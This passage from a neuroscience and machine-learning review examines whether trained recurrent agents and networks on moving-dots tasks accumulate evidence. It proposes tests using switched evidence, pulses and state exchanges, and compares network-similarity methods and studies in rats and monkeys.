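where m is the probability that a sample falls between −2 and −1, u that it exceeds +2, and d that it falls below −2. The first factor is the chance that such a sample arrives before the trial ends, and the second is the chance that the detector then answers correctly. The formula for erroneous changes has the same form.

| Mean of each sample | Final accuracy | Corrective changes | Erroneous changes |
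|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 41.5% | 6.5% |
| 1.0 | 99.2% | 11.7% | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 99.9% | 1.9% | 0.04% |

The detector reproduces both of the agent's results, though it stores no samples. Its reversals are rarer when the motion is strong, and most of them are corrective. The percentages are high because this criterion is lenient and the detector waits a long time when the motion is weak.

The four-step rule partly protects against this. In a layer with no memory, the effect of one sample disappears after three steps, when the next frame arrives, so a single misleading sample would not count. Two in a row would, and so would one sample in a recurrent layer if its effect lasted one step longer.

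An obvious control is to apply the same decoder and criteria to the memoryless agents, which Wispinski and colleagues had already trained but did not include in the published analysis of reversals. The decoder might find few reversals in these agents, because their decision-related activity appears only on the last step, and that result would favour the researchers' interpretation. If the decoder found many reversals, with the usual excess of corrections, decoded reversals would not be evidence of accumulation.

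### What counts as new information

Wispinski and colleagues describe the agents as changing their minds "in the face of new information". The direction and coherence of the motion stayed fixed within every trial, so the only new information was the chance movement of the dots. On a trial with rightward motion, a run of frames might happen to favour left, and later frames would tend to favour right.

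The agents had no internal noise during the tests, and the layer's state started at zero on every trial, so two trials with the same frames and the same starting time would unfold identically. Every reversal in these agents must therefore be caused by the dots, whereas in people and monkeys noisy neurons or a lapse of attention can also cause one.

The latest dots may not have caused the reversal, because the layer's own dynamics could carry the DV across the line some time after the frames responsible. To test this, a researcher could replay the trial with the frames unchanged up to a certain moment and neutral afterwards. If the reversal still happens, the agent didn't need the later evidence. Moving the cut-off earlier, frame by frame, would show when the reversal became inevitable.

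### Circuits that reverse with and without new evidence

Hand-built circuits help here because their designers know the mechanism. Albantakis and Deco (2011), in *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making*, used a circuit of 1,000 spiking neurons in which two groups compete, the type of network that Wong and Wang simplified. Changes of mind can occur in this circuit, even though its choice states are stable, because the first decision comes before the circuit has settled into one of them. A group makes the first decision when its firing passes 44 spikes per second and leads the other group's by at least 10. The other group can still overtake it, and if that group meets the same criteria within 380 milliseconds, this counts as a change of mind.

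With parameters adjusted by hand, the circuit came reasonably close to the accuracy, response times and frequency of reversals that Resulaj and colleagues had found in people. It made slightly too many corrective changes and too few erroneous ones. On trials with a reversal, chance fluctuations in the input turned against the initial choice after the first decision. With strong motion, the steady input was enough to undo an initial error without such fluctuations. Without motion input, a reversal was very unlikely.

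The reversals depended on how much input the two groups shared. They matched the human data when the shared input was close to the level at which an additional stable state appears, in which both groups are fairly active and neither wins. Near that level, the circuit takes longer to leave the undecided state. Less shared input produced too few reversals, and with more, the circuit often failed to decide when the motion was weak.

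This suggests a way to distinguish the circuit from a model that tracks only the difference between left and right. An experimenter could compare a display in which 10% of the dots move right and 20% left with one in which 30% move right and 40% left. The difference is the same, but Albantakis and Deco predict more reversals, faster responses and lower accuracy with the second display. They caution that a diffusion model could produce the same results if the second display were also noisier, so the experimenter would have to control the fluctuations. The experimenter could easily give the same displays to a trained agent.

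The circuit of Atiya and colleagues can reverse its choice after the evidence has ended. They built it to explain an experiment in which 11 people watched dots for 800 milliseconds and then moved a mouse to one of two targets. People changed their minds in about 3% of trials. In 82% of those trials, the person started to respond after the dots had gone, and in 72% of these, or about 59% of all changes, the reversal came more than 450 milliseconds after the dots disappeared. Earlier work suggested that delayed evidence can reverse a choice only within about 450 milliseconds of the start of a response, so Atiya and colleagues concluded that delayed evidence didn't cause most of the changes.

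Their circuit adds a third group of cells to Wong and Wang's two. From 600 milliseconds after motion onset, this group sums the activity of the two competing groups and excites both equally. If the competition stays unresolved, the excitation grows until the two choice states disappear and only an undecided state remains. The excitation then fades, the choice states return, and noise can push the circuit into the opposite choice. The delay also explains why the model reversed only in the third of trials with the slowest initial responses, whereas people sometimes reversed after fast responses too.

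Both circuits reverse more often when the motion is weak, and both make more corrective than erroneous changes, at least when the motion is moderately strong. But only the first normally needs continuing evidence to reverse, since the second relies on noise. The same patterns in the trained agents therefore don't show which kind of process is at work, although a deterministic agent can't rely on noise.

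### Evidence that changes sides

The direct way to show that an agent responds to new information is to change the evidence partway through a trial. A literature search found no study that tested a trained recurrent network on moving dots, or a similar task, with evidence that switched sides mid-trial and stayed switched. The search may have missed one, and several studies come close.

According to Albantakis and Deco, Wang's original hand-built spiking circuit from 2002 could produce a change of mind when its motion input was inverted. If the inversion came after the first decision, the new motion had to be substantially stronger than the old.

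Esmaily, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning*, trained an agent that is a table of values, not a recurrent network. Its state is a running total of the samples, and it learns from rewards whether to choose left, choose right or wait in each state. After training, they inserted a 200-millisecond pulse whose second half reversed the first, so that its net evidence was zero. The agent responded more slowly but no less accurately, as a previous experiment had found in live subjects.

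That pulse does not separate accumulation from extrema detection. An accumulator adds the first half and then subtracts it again, which delays the decision without favouring either side. If an extrema detector without internal noise has not responded during the first half, none of those samples was extreme, so their mirror images in the second half can't be extreme either. The detector would therefore also lose time without losing accuracy. Esmaily and colleagues also trained a version of the agent that keeps only the latest sample. With high enough sensitivity, it produced the standard accuracy and response-time curves, although it was slower than the accumulating version.

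Other networks are trained on tasks with reversals on a longer timescale. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* studies tasks in which the better of two options changes between trials, and the network has to combine the outcomes of several trials before switching. This involves accumulating evidence, but not revising a single decision as it forms.

### A decisive test

A better test would begin by checking the decoded preference. A researcher can copy the agent's state at any step, remove the copy's option to wait, and see whether it picks left or right. Repeating this at every step would reveal the agent's provisional choice without a decoder. The check is imperfect because training gives the agent little practice at choosing a side in states where it would normally wait.

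The researcher could then compare two trials that begin with different motion, one rightward and one leftward, and continue with the same leftward frames. If the agent has no memory, its activity in the two trials becomes identical as soon as the latest four frames match. Any remaining difference comes from something the agent has stored. To show that the agent sums evidence, the researcher would vary the length of the first part while blocking responses, so that the trial doesn't end early. If each sample moves the total by 0.5 on average, six rightward samples bring it to 3, and six leftward samples are needed to return it to zero; after twelve rightward samples, twelve leftward ones are needed. An agent that had stored a single striking sample would not need more contrary evidence after a longer first part.

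Motion pulses would show how much each moment contributes to the decision. Steinemann and colleagues added a weak 100-millisecond pulse at a random time on half of their monkeys' trials. With the agent, a researcher could replay a trial that contains a reversal and add a pulse favouring the original side at different times before the reversal. If the pulse adds 1 to the total and each later sample moves the total back by 0.5, the reversal should come two samples later, regardless of when the pulse arrived. *Linear Deterministic Accumulator Models of Simple Choice* describes experiments by Usher and McClelland that used brief contradictory pulses in this way. Late pulses influenced some people more, as expected if the accumulator leaks. Early pulses influenced others more, as expected if accumulators compete. Some people weighted early and late pulses equally.

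The remaining step is to change the stored total directly. The researcher takes two trials at the same time point, one leaning left and one leaning right, swaps only the part of the network's state thought to hold the total, and lets both continue with the same dots. The network should then behave in each trial as if it had received the other trial's evidence. In an LSTM, the swap must include the cell state.

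Zhao and Ji (2026), in *History-bearing thalamocortical signals reconstruct and redirect later decisions in a circuit model*, made a similar exchange in nine recurrent circuits of 500 units that other researchers had trained on a sound task. The circuits judged clear stimuli and then an ambiguous one, whose right answer depended on what had come before. Zhao and Ji recorded the signals passing from one simulated brain area to another after opposite histories, then swapped them. The swap redirected later choices, even when the circuit had correctly judged a strong stimulus in between. It replaced a signal passing between areas rather than a total built up within one decision, but the result shows that this kind of test can work.

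The researcher also has to find the right part of the state to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that uses gradient descent to adjust a set of directions until swapping the activity along them between two runs has the effect that swapping a hypothesised variable should have. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applied this method to recurrent networks, including LSTMs, that had learned to match quantities, and found a variable that acts as a count. But with a more flexible transformation, the same networks matched conceptually different programmes with more than 95% accuracy. A researcher should therefore fix the directions on ordinary trials and test them on switched ones.

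| Mechanism | Evidence switches sides | Pulse before a reversal | Exchange of the stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Reversal takes longer after a longer first part | Same delay whenever the pulse arrives | Choice shifts in proportion to the total |
| Attractor competition | Reversal becomes very hard once one side is well ahead | Effect depends on the state when the pulse arrives | Small differences grow into a full choice |
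| Extrema detection | Earlier motion makes no difference | No effect unless it triggers a response | There is no total to exchange |

The table assumes an agent trained on motion that never switches, as the existing agents were. In *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015) derived the best strategy when switches are expected. It is a leaky accumulator whose bounds limit the total without ending accumulation, and whose dynamics depend on the expected switch rate. People in two tasks learned the switch rates imperfectly but used them in roughly this way. Rats studied by Boyd-Meredith and colleagues also discounted old clicks. An experimenter could train new agents with different switch rates and measure how long each one retains a pulse. If the agents accumulate evidence, those trained on more frequent switches should lose the pulse sooner,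 while extrema detectors would retain none of it at any switch rate.

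## Whether networks trained on one task share one mechanism

Even a decisive test on one agent would show only how that agent decides, because repeating the same training can produce a different mechanism. Researchers therefore train many networks and compare them to find out which mechanisms a training procedure tends to produce. Their answers depend on the task and on what they count as a difference between networks.

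### Same fixed points, different geometry

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The tasks were to remember three binary signals, to produce a sine wave at a requested frequency, and to add up one of two noisy signals while ignoring the other. For each task, they combined four types of recurrent network (including LSTMs), two choices of the function f, three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, and trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starting points.

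Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares the geometry of two networks' activity. It keeps the principal components that hold about 95% of each network's variance, finds the weighted sums of the two sets of components that correlate most strongly, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear transformation turns one network's retained activity into the other's. By this measure, the networks formed groups by type and by their function f, even though they had all learned the same task.

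The networks' fixed points were much more alike. In the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it went next. The maps of fixed points and transitions were very similar across network types. In the adding task, every type formed an approximate line attractor. Plain recurrent networks stored the total in a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while LSTMs and other gated networks spread it over many modes with eigenvalues near 1.

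However, the adding task allowed few other strategies, because the networks had to output the running total, which an extrema detector can't do. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also searched for fixed points with the noisy signals set to zero. When they compared the maps, they left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points (less than 10% of the networks), which were perhaps the most likely to work differently.

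They also found that SVCCA could score a trained network as more similar to an untrained one than to another trained network with a different function f. A high score therefore doesn't even show that both networks can do the task.

### Different solutions that appear on unusual inputs

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found more variety. In their simplest example, they trained 10,000 networks of two neurons to move from one state to another in a fixed time. Some networks settled near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it while their activity was dying away. Looking only at the required moment would not distinguish these behaviors.

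They then trained 400 plain recurrent networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks. In one task, the network received two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and had to respond when the same interval had passed again after the second pulse. Some networks followed one path through their state space before the second pulse and a different path after it. Others used a single path as a countdown. The first pulse started the countdown, and the second sent the network back to an earlier point on the path. Both kinds were accurate on ordinary trials, but when the second pulse came much later than in training, a countdown network responded before that pulse arrived.

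Turner and colleagues summarised each network's long-run behaviour as a small graph, and four graphs covered 93% of the 400 plain networks. The most common solution among gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, appeared in none of those 400 networks. In a different kind of task, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) found that 20 identically trained networks varied in how they switched between rhythms (*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*).

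Turner and colleagues tested networks on adding up one of two signals and found, using unusual inputs, that the networks differed in degree but not in kind, which agrees with the earlier study. They suggest that a task constrains networks more if it requires an informative output at every moment instead of one answer at the end. The moving-dots task requires only one answer, and agents with and without memory both learned it, so it has at least two solutions.

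### Comparing dynamics instead of shapes

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how activity changes over time. The researcher combines each network's activity at several successive moments into one long list of numbers, which makes nonlinear dynamics easier to approximate with linear ones. The researcher then fits a matrix A that predicts the next list from the current one. The distance between networks X and Y is

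d(X, Y) = min ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and C is the rotation or reflection that makes the distance smallest. Two networks can therefore have a small distance even if different units carry the same activity.

Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, tested a faster version of this method on a simulated ring attractor, a closed loop of stable states. Bending the ring out of shape did not affect the score, but turning it into a line attractor did. Speed matters because 2,880 networks form more than four million pairs to compare.

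The standard method doesn't account for input, but whether a network accumulates evidence depends on how the evidence enters it. In the earlier example with units a and b, the network stored an input that added 1 to b, but lost one that added 1 to a and subtracted 1 from b. Suppose two networks share those recurrent connections, but the first receives evidence as the stored input and the second receives it as the lost input. Their true A matrices are identical, so their distance is zero, yet only the first network accumulates evidence.

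Input can also distort the estimate of A. An input-aware version of DSA therefore fits

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

where u is the known input and B describes how it enters. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) describes tests of this version's core estimator on simulated systems. When the true eigenvalue was 0.60, an ordinary fit gave values up to 0.671 as the input grew stronger, while the input-aware estimate stayed at 0.600. But the input-aware estimate became unreliable when the input depended strongly on the system's own state. This could be a problem for the agents with a simulated arm, since their input includes the arm's position. The estimator also gave a feedforward chain an eigenvalue of about 0.5, although the true value is 0, so a similarity score based on it could misclassify a chain.

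### What narrows the range of solutions

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what makes networks more or less alike. They trained 3,400 networks, 50 for each version of four tasks: remembering binary signals, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from velocity. They compared the networks' dynamics using DSA, their connection weights after matching units as well as possible, and their errors when the trial or delay was twice as long as in training.

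| Change | Variety in dynamics | Variety in weights | Variety in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Less | More | Less |
| Stronger feature learning | Less | More | More |
| Larger network | Less | Less | Less |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Less | Less | Less |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on the random patterns it started with. Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on the training task but made their behaviour on longer trials more varied. Two networks with a small DSA distance may therefore respond differently to new inputs. The distance also has no absolute scale, because it depends on the analyst's settings. Huang and colleagues used the same settings for all networks trained on a given task, and compared trajectories within one network to get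 a baseline.

In an experiment directly relevant to accumulation, Huang and colleagues modified a task in which networks compared two pulses and reported only which was larger. When the networks also had to report the size of the difference, their dynamics became more alike and additional line attractors appeared. Training networks to produce a graded output may therefore create the line attractors that a later analysis finds.

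The training algorithm can also favour one kind of solution. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied a linear network that receives a pulse and has to output its size after a delay τ. Many networks can do this, so they looked for those with the lowest value of

activity cost + λ × weight cost

The activity penalty is the total squared activity over time, and the weight penalty is the sum of the squared recurrent and input weights. When λ is large, the best network holds the pulse in a single persistent mode, much like a line attractor. Ordinary training from small initial weights leads to a similar solution. When λ is small, the best network resembles a long chain that keeps activity low during the delay and amplifies it just before the answer.

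The low-activity solution is more sensitive to noise. Let x(t) be the network's response to a pulse of size 1, and q(t) the effect on the final output of a small change in each unit at time t. For the pulse to reach the output at full size, q(t) · x(t) must equal 1 throughout the delay. Write E_x and E_q for the total squared sizes of the response and of this sensitivity over time. Then

E_x E_q ≥ τ²

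A network at this limit can halve the penalty it incurs for activity only by doubling the variance that noise adds to its output. Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off, and when activity was penalized heavily enough, they no longer stored the memory in stable fixed points. Networks between the two extremes, trained with noise, best matched features of recordings from a premotor area in mice.

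In the low-activity networks, the activity patterns with the most variance did not have the most influence on the output. Among similarity measures, SVCCA discards low-variance patterns, and DSA often does too when it reduces the number of dimensions, so two networks could score as similar even if the activity that determines their answers differs.

Alternatives to attractors also exist for more standard tasks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find them by training networks one after another and penalising each for activity that can be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier networks. The resulting networks still did the tasks but didn't use fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds to keep track of information. Researchers may find line attractors so often partly because ordinary training favours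 them.

### Rats that solve the same task differently

Animals trained on one task can also differ. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues trained rats to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or right and had a low or high frequency. A cue at the start of each trial indicated whether the rat should identify the more common side or the more common frequency, so it had to add up one feature and ignore the other. Pagan and colleagues recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal areas in seven rats.

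Their theory assumes that the rat's running total lies on a line attractor that points in the same direction in both contexts, as the recordings suggested. The lasting effect of a pulse is then ℓ · d, where ℓ is the left eigenvector and d is the push that the pulse gives to the state. To do the task, a network needs ℓ · d to be larger when the feature is relevant. Write Δ for the difference between the relevant and irrelevant contexts, and ⟨ ⟩ for the average of the two. Then

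Δ(ℓ · d) = ⟨ℓ⟩ · Δd∥ + ⟨ℓ⟩ · Δd⊥ + Δℓ · ⟨d⟩

Here Δd∥ is the part of the change in input that points along the attractor, and Δd⊥ is the part perpendicular to it. Pagan and colleagues call the three terms direct input modulation, indirect input modulation and selection-vector modulation. Any network that does the task under these assumptions uses some mixture of the three, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure mechanisms.

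The network with units a and b can illustrate all three, with a holding the total:

- **Direct:** a relevant pulse adds 1 to a, and an irrelevant pulse adds nothing.
- **Indirect:** a relevant pulse adds 1 to b, which passes it on to a, and an irrelevant pulse adds nothing.
- **Selection vector:** every pulse adds 1 to b, but the connection from b to a is off when the feature is irrelevant.

The table shows how far apart a is in the two contexts after one pulse.

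| Steps after the pulse | Direct | Indirect | Selection vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

An experimenter who tracks the total can therefore recognise the direct mechanism but can't distinguish the other two. The table also implies that the mechanisms should affect behaviour differently. If a rat uses the direct mechanism, context should change the influence of early and late pulses by the same amount. With either of the other mechanisms, context should change the influence of the last few pulses less, because the rat chooses before their effects have had time to differ between contexts.

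The rats varied widely on both the neural and the behavioural measure, and the same rat could score differently for side and for frequency. As the theory predicted, the two measures were correlated (r = −0.73 across 14 points, one for each rat and feature). Pagan and colleagues took the neural measure from pulses in the first half of the trial and the behavioural measure from pulses in the second half, so shared measurement noise probably does not explain the correlation. But the 14 points come from only seven rats, and the correlation leaves almost half of the variance unexplained.

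Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 artificial networks on the task, and most ended up near the selection-vector corner. Mante and colleagues had proposed the selection-vector mechanism for monkeys after finding it in trained networks whose average activity resembled the monkeys'. But Pagan and colleagues could build networks anywhere in the triangle, all with similar average activity. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism, and training many more networks the same way might never have revealed the alternatives.

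### One small circuit in 200 networks

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, looked for a mechanism in the connections. Their networks judged either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. They modelled each network's activity as

y = Qx

where y is the activity of all the units, x is the activity of a circuit with only eight nodes, and Q spreads the circuit's activity across the units. Two nodes represent context, four represent colour and motion, and two represent the choice. The method adjusts the connections between the nodes until the small circuit reproduces both the network's activity and its choices.

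For a network of 50 units, the circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in activity. Its context nodes inhibited the nodes for the irrelevant feature. Langdon and Engel inferred the circuit without looking at the network's weights. When they then projected the real weights onto the same eight patterns, the resulting connections correlated at 0.89 with those of the circuit. They also weakened the corresponding inhibition in the full network, and it started to respond to irrelevant colour, as expected from the circuit. These checks are more convincing than the fit, because a wrong circuit can also fit well.

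Langdon and Engel repeated the analysis on 200 networks and found three clusters of circuits. All three suppressed the irrelevant feature, but two did so with lopsided connections. Whether the networks share one mechanism therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. They also found the selection-vector mechanism in their networks, and regard it as a local, linear description of the same inhibition. This fits what Pagan and colleagues found in ordinary trained networks.

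Langdon and Engel also applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. Earlier analyses of the same data had found almost no suppression of the irrelevant feature, but the circuit model found clear suppression. Both results can be correct, because they concern different directions in the same neural activity. In an artificial network, pushing activity along the circuit model's motion direction changed the network's choices, but pushing it along a decoder's motion direction hardly affected them.

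The evidence from the monkeys is weaker because nobody altered their neural connections. The irrelevant feature was less suppressed when the monkeys made errors, as the mechanism predicts, but the circuit's eight dimensions accounted for only 11% of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 7% in the other's. Langdon and Engel also fitted responses averaged over trials, and Pagan's engineered networks show that very different mechanisms can produce similar averages.

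### How many networks, and how many animals?

Suppose a researcher examines n randomly chosen networks from one training procedure and finds the same mechanism in all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of networks that work differently could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Networks or animals examined | Share that could work differently |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
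| 50 | 6% |

A single example network, such as the agent whose reversals Wispinski and colleagues decoded, can show that a training procedure can produce a mechanism, but not that it usually does. Similarly, many of the monkey experiments used two animals, and even if both clearly use the same mechanism, most other monkeys might not.

Averaging across animals can hide differences between them. If context changes the influence of early and late pulses equally in one rat, but changes the influence of late pulses much less in another, the average will show context having a slightly smaller effect on late pulses than on early ones, a pattern that neither rat shows.

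Training more networks from new random starting points shows more reliably which mechanisms one training procedure produces, but it doesn't remove that procedure's bias toward some mechanisms. A researcher could run the pulse and exchange tests on all ten of the 180 Hz dots agents, then on new agents trained with noisy units or a penalty on activity. If the new agents earned as much reward without a line attractor, any line attractor in the original agents would reflect how they were trained more than what the task requires.
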